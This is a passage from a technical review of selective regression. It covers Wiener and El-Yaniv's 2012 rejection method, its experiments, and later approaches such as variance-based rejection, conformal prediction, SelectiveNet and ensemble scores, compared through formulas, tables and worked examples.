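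Wiener and El-Yaniv first measured the average absolute difference between f̂ and f* on the accepted cases. On all five datasets, it rose steadily with coverage and was significantly lower than the baseline's. They also measured the test error on the accepted cases, which rose with coverage too. It was lower than the baseline's along the entire curve on four datasets and statistically indistinguishable from it on the fifth. They plotted these results on logarithmic axes and gave no table of values, so the direction of the differences is clearer than their size.

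The true f* is unknown for real data. As a substitute they used the least-squares fit to the entire dataset, including the training and test cases. How much of each dataset a single trial used varied widely:

| Dataset | Cases | Features | Share of cases used in one trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| bodyfat | 252 | 14 | 91% |
| housing | 506 | 13 | 45% |
| space_ga | 3,107 | 6 | 7% |
| cpusmall | 8,192 | 12 | 3% |
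| cadata | 20,640 | 8 | 1% |

For cadata the substitute is probably close to the f* of the wider population. For bodyfat it comes from only 252 cases, so it has estimation error. It also shares 30 of those cases with f̂, which makes the two look closer than they should. Both methods used the same substitute, so these problems affect the measured distances more than the comparison between the methods.

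The nearest-neighbour baseline was weak for a linear model. In the five-point example, it would accept x = 2 before x = 0.5 because 2 is a training input, even though the data determine the line much better at 0.5, where the leverage is 0.225, than at 2, where it is 0.6. The textbook standard error would have been a more demanding baseline, but it would have produced exactly the same curves as the new method. The experiments are therefore equally good evidence for rejecting inputs with wide textbook intervals.

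Using only 30 training cases also makes this kind of rejection more effective. If the relation is linear and the noise has constant variance, the expected squared error of a prediction is the noise variance times 1 + h, where h is the input's leverage, according to UT Austin. The average leverage of the training inputs is the number of coefficients divided by the number of cases. For the 13 features of the housing data, without an intercept, that is 0.43 with 30 cases but only 0.0013 with 10,000. With 10,000 cases, rejecting high-leverage inputs would therefore barely lower the test error unless some test inputs were extremely unusual.

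El-Yaniv and Wiener used the theorem only to rank the test cases. They noted that any constant above 1 could replace σ² without changing the ranking. They did not calculate a valid σ or report how often f* stayed within the bound, and they set the coverage themselves. The experiments therefore do not test the numerical guarantee of closeness or the guarantee of coverage.

With so few cases, the numerical bound would have been very loose. Even for a single function with normal errors, 30 cases and δ = 0.05 require a σ of about 1.96. On the housing data, the bound at a typical training input would then be about six times the root-mean-square residual.

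## How later work on selective regression used the paper

After 2012 Wiener and El-Yaniv concentrated on classification. In their 2015 journal paper, they grouped the regression method with their classifiers under the name pointwise-competitive prediction. They also cited the 2012 paper for its computational result, because they named linear regression as one of two cases where a program can find constrained fits efficiently.

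The 2012 paper left two extensions to a full version: additive margins for bounded losses, and a disagreement coefficient that leaves out radii below a cutoff r0. The cutoff keeps the coefficient finite for every class, because a probability divided by a radius above r0 is always below 1/r0. The resulting coverage guarantee is useful if the coefficient grows more slowly than 1/r0 as r0 shrinks. Wiener and El-Yaniv carried out both extensions in 2015, for classification rather than regression.

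The computer science bibliography dblp lists no journal version of the regression paper. Its entries for Wiener after 2012 are his 2013 thesis, work on classification and active learning, and a 2017 preprint on a performance measure. The abstract of Wiener's thesis seminar includes selective regression among the topics, but its specific results concern classification and active learning, and it mentions neither extension for regression.

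El-Yaniv and Wiener had also proposed using their bound for active regression, by measuring outcomes where the bound is large. For linear functions, this means choosing the inputs with the highest leverage. Adding an input with leverage h multiplies the determinant of XᵀX by 1 + h, so the input with the highest leverage increases it most. Statisticians already knew choosing such inputs as a greedy rule for D-optimal experimental design.

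### Comparison with two related frameworks

Wiener and El-Yaniv compared their approach with "knows what it knows" (KWIK) learning, a framework from reinforcement learning. A KWIK learner must also either predict accurately or answer "I don't know". The framework assumes that the class contains the true function, and an adversary chooses both that function and the training data. Any method that succeeds under these conditions also works on independently drawn data, but the reverse is not true. They wrote that the adversary rules out useful coverage for all the interesting classes their approach could handle.

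In the earlier example of a classifier whose cutoff lies between 3 and 5, the adversary can ask about 4 and then forever keep asking about the middle of whichever gap remains. The learner can never answer these questions, whereas independent draws rarely land in the shrinking gap. Noise-free linear regression with d coefficients is easier because the learner can answer whenever an input is a linear combination of earlier inputs, and at most d inputs are not.

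Their second comparison was with conformal prediction, which gives a set of possible outcomes for each input, usually an interval in regression. A user can reject inputs whose intervals are very wide. A 95% conformal interval contains the outcome 95% of the time on average over training samples and test inputs. That average could come from 100% coverage on half the inputs and 90% on the other half. The 2012 guarantee holds at every accepted input, but it bounds the prediction's distance from f*, not from the outcome.

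The two approaches also count errors differently. A conformal predictor is wrong only when its set misses the outcome, so it can make its error rate as low as the user likes by giving larger sets, whereas a pointwise-competitive predictor cannot bring its error on accepted inputs below the noise level on those inputs.

Wiener and El-Yaniv described the conformal guarantee as asymptotic, which fits the online version they discussed. The common "split" version, which sets the interval widths using a separate calibration sample, has a guarantee at any sample size if the calibration and test cases are exchangeable. Cases drawn independently from the same distribution meet this condition.

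Some conformal methods now abstain because they have too little relevant data, a problem that also motivated the 2012 method. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, tested 12 methods on conditions absent from the training data, such as higher temperatures or a new type of engine fault. Eleven always returned an interval, and on average their 95% intervals contained only 40% to 75% of the outcomes. The twelfth abstains when too few calibration cases resemble the new input, which happened 85% of the time. It was still unreliable on one dataset, where its intervals contained only 67% of outcomes for the few inputs it answered.

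### Rejecting inputs with noisy outcomes

The usual criterion in later work is to reject inputs where outcomes vary widely, even if the best prediction is known. Let μ(x) be the conditional mean of the outcome and v(x) its conditional variance:

v(x) = E[(y − μ(x))² | x]

Denis, Hebiri and Zaoui (2020), in *Regression with reject option and application to kNN*, derived the optimal rule when each rejection has a fixed cost λ. They minimized

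E[(f(x) − y)² · g(x)] + λ · P(g(x) = 0)

At any input x, the prediction with the lowest expected loss is μ(x), and that loss is v(x). The loss from rejecting is λ. The optimal rule therefore predicts μ(x) where v(x) ≤ λ and rejects everywhere else.

A fixed cost does not directly control how many inputs the rule rejects. Denis and colleagues therefore also found the rule with the lowest error among those that reject at most a share ρ of inputs. This rule has the same form, with λ set so that exactly a share ρ of inputs have a variance above it. This assumes that v(x) has a continuous distribution, so no sizeable group of inputs has the same variance.

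To apply the rule, they estimate μ from labelled data and then estimate v by fitting a second regression to the squared residuals. They need only inputs without outcomes to set the threshold. With N such inputs, the rejection rate differs from its target by order 1/√N on average. The approach works with any consistent estimators of μ and v, including nearest neighbours and random forests, whereas the 2012 method needs the function with the lowest training error in a fixed class.

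Denis and colleagues wrote that the literature very rarely considers rejection in regression, and they named one exception, a method based on empirical risk minimization that keeps predictions within ε of the "regression function" with high probability. From this description, the exception is the 2012 paper. By "regression function" they mean the conditional mean, not f*. They contrasted the method with their own approach, which they presented as an extension of classification with a reject option.

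They also derived a formula for how far any selective regressor falls short of the optimum at cost λ. With g* for the optimal selection function, the shortfall is

E[(f(x) − μ(x))² · g(x)] + E[|v(x) − λ| · 1{g(x) ≠ g*(x)}]

The first term measures how far accepted predictions are from the conditional mean. If F contains μ, the 2012 guarantee keeps this term below ε². The second term is the loss from accepting noisy inputs and rejecting clean ones, which the 2012 method does not address.

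Recent work treats the variance rule as standard. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) used it to define selective prediction with squared loss, where the user predicts whenever the model's predictive variance is at most the penalty for abstaining. They showed that ranking models by mean squared error matches this decision problem only when the penalty is infinite, so that the user never abstains.

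### A line with a noisy middle

The two criteria can select opposite halves of the data. Suppose x is uniform between −1 and 1, the mean outcome is x, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 − |x|. The noise is then greatest at 0 and absent at both ends. F contains all straight lines, so f*(x) = x.

If each rule accepts half the inputs, the 2012 method accepts those in the middle, where leverage is lowest. The variance rule accepts those at the two ends, as it does at a rejection cost of 0.25. The table shows approximate expected results with 1,000 training cases.

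| Rule | Accepted inputs | Mean squared distance to f* | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rejection | all | 0.00043 | 0.334 |
| 2012 method | \|x\| < 0.5 | 0.00036 | 0.584 |
| Variance rule | \|x\| > 0.5 | 0.00051 | 0.084 |

The 2012 method selects the half where the fitted line is closer to f*. But with this much data the line is accurate everywhere, and nearly all the error is noise. Keeping the middle therefore raises the mean squared error by about three quarters, and keeping the ends lowers it by about the same amount.

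The variance rule has the opposite weakness. If the noise is the same everywhere, v(x) is constant, so the rule can't rank inputs for rejection, even when one lies far outside the training data. The 2012 method would reject that input first.

### Uncertainty in the variance estimate

Nobody knows v(x) in practice, and an estimate of it can be badly wrong where data are sparse. Noskov, Fishkov and Panov (2023), in *Selective Nonparametric Regression via Testing*, therefore accept an input only if the data provide statistical evidence that its variance is below the cost λ. They estimate the mean and variance at x from nearby training cases. In the simplest version, k neighbours have equal weight, and the method predicts if

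v̂(x) ≤ λ · (1 − z · √(2/k))

z depends on the permitted probability of accepting an input whose true variance is λ or more. If this probability is 5%, z is 1.645, and the estimated variance must be below about 77% of λ with 100 neighbours, or about 26% with 10. With five or fewer neighbours, the right-hand side is negative, so the method always rejects. At 50%, z is 0, which gives the rule of Denis and colleagues.

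In the noisy-middle example with a cost of 0.25, this method would reject both the middle and an input such as x = 3, which has no neighbours. It handles sparse data better than the plain variance rule does, but it tests the uncertainty of v̂, not of the prediction. Noskov and colleagues bounded the expected shortfall from the optimum at individual inputs, assuming that the mean and variance are smooth. Their review of related work presents Denis and colleagues' rule as the earlier approach and does not mention the 2012 paper.

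### Learning to predict and reject together

In 2019, El-Yaniv and Yonatan Geifman introduced SelectiveNet, a neural network that learns its own rejection rule. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (Rubi and Katz, 2026) describes its training procedure. For each input, the network outputs a prediction and a gate value between 0 and 1. Training minimizes the average loss weighted by the gate, with a penalty if the average gate value falls below a target acceptance rate. An auxiliary output learns from all inputs, which keeps the network from fitting only the cases it accepts. With squared loss, this is essentially the fixed-rate problem of Denis and colleagues, so a perfectly trained SelectiveNet would also reject by conditional variance.

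*When No-Rejection Learning is Consistent for Regression with Rejection* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proved that training the regressor and the rejection rule together can get stuck, even if the distribution is fully known. Once the rule rejects an input, the regressor stops learning from it. If the prediction there was poor only because training had not yet improved it, the error remains and the rule keeps rejecting. The paper instead fits the regressor to all the data and learns the rejection rule afterwards. This reaches the optimum in the limit if the class of regressors contains the conditional mean and the rejection rule is learned well enough.

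For a fixed regressor f, Li and colleagues' rule rejects x if the expected squared error there exceeds λ. That error is v(x) plus the squared distance between f(x) and μ(x), so the rule can also reject inputs where a badly chosen class leaves f far from μ. In the earlier example of the constant 1/3 fitted to Y = X², with λ = 0.1, the rule rejects inputs more than about 0.81 from zero and those within about 0.13 of it. The 2012 method accepts the inputs near zero first. Li and colleagues discuss SelectiveNet and the work of Denis and colleagues in their literature review, but not the 2012 paper.

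### Combining noise and lack of data

A prediction can fail because outcomes are noisy or because the model is wrong. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025) compared rejection scores for both causes. The Bayes risk is the error that would remain with a perfect model, the excess risk is the additional error of the actual model, and the total risk is their sum. They estimated all three with ensembles, sets of neural networks trained separately on the same task. For squared error, their basic estimate of the Bayes risk is the average noise variance that the networks predict, and their estimate of the excess risk is twice the variance of the networks' mean predictions.

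This excess risk is the closest counterpart to the 2012 bound, because both measure how much functions fitted to the same data differ at an input. The bound uses the largest difference within the low-error set G, while an ensemble provides only a few functions. Wiener and El-Yaniv explained in 2015 that agreement among most functions is not enough for their guarantee, because f* might be the one function that differs from all the others at some input.

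Fishkov and colleagues tested the scores on two tasks. In selective prediction, a lower result means a score is better at rejecting inaccurate predictions. In detecting unfamiliar inputs, the result is the probability that a score ranks an unfamiliar input above a familiar one.

| Score for squared error | Selective prediction (lower is better) | Detecting unfamiliar inputs (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
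| Bayes risk | 0.357 | 0.714 |
| Excess risk | 0.325 | 0.820 |
| Total risk | 0.320 | 0.792 |

In selective prediction, the results for excess and total risk differ by no more than the reported uncertainty of about 0.007, so disagreement alone did nearly as well as the combined score, and better than predicted noise. This doesn't contradict the optimality of the variance rule, which assumes that the true variance is known. The result also depends on the error measure. With the logarithmic score, which measures the quality of the whole predicted distribution, excess risk did worse than Bayes risk, at 0.397 against 0.356.

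They also used the scores to choose which outcomes to measure, a use El-Yaniv and Wiener had proposed for their bound. The squared-error scores all had average ranks between 16 and 17.5, compared with 20.5 for random choice (lower is better). The ranks varied widely between runs, so the experiment gives no clear reason to prefer disagreement over predicted noise for this purpose.

Rubi and Katz found disagreement much less useful for rejection. They trained ensembles of five networks that predict intervals and compared two ways of choosing which inputs to reject, one based on disagreement between the networks' point predictions and the other on interval width. Rejecting by disagreement gave the higher error on 18 of 20 datasets. It did worst relative to interval width on datasets where the noise varied most between inputs (rank correlation −0.87). The noisy-middle example shows how this can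 happen.

Their own method, SelPI, learns a prediction, an interval and a rejection rule together. It accepts an input only if two gates both accept it. The first gate learns where the interval is likely to miss the outcome, and the second learns where the point prediction is likely to be poor. On 18 tabular datasets, interval width was a good guide to large prediction errors but a worse-than-random guide to missed outcomes, because wide intervals miss less often. On the scale used for the detection results above, where 0.5 is chance, width scored 0.38 for detecting misses and the first gate scored 0.79.

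When SelPI accepted about 55% of inputs, its root-mean-square error was a median of 31% lower than that of a similar model that made a prediction for every input. At 70% acceptance, it had a lower error than SelectiveNet on 14 of the 18 datasets, the same error on two and a higher error on two. SelectiveNet was better at estimating age from photographs, with an average error of 6.3 years compared with 7.6 for SelPI's best run at similar acceptance rates. SelPI has no finite-sample guarantee for the inputs it accepts.

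Neither Rubi and Katz nor Fishkov and colleagues cite the 2012 regression paper. Rubi and Katz cite El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 classification paper for the curve that plots error against coverage, and they cite Denis and colleagues for the variance rule.
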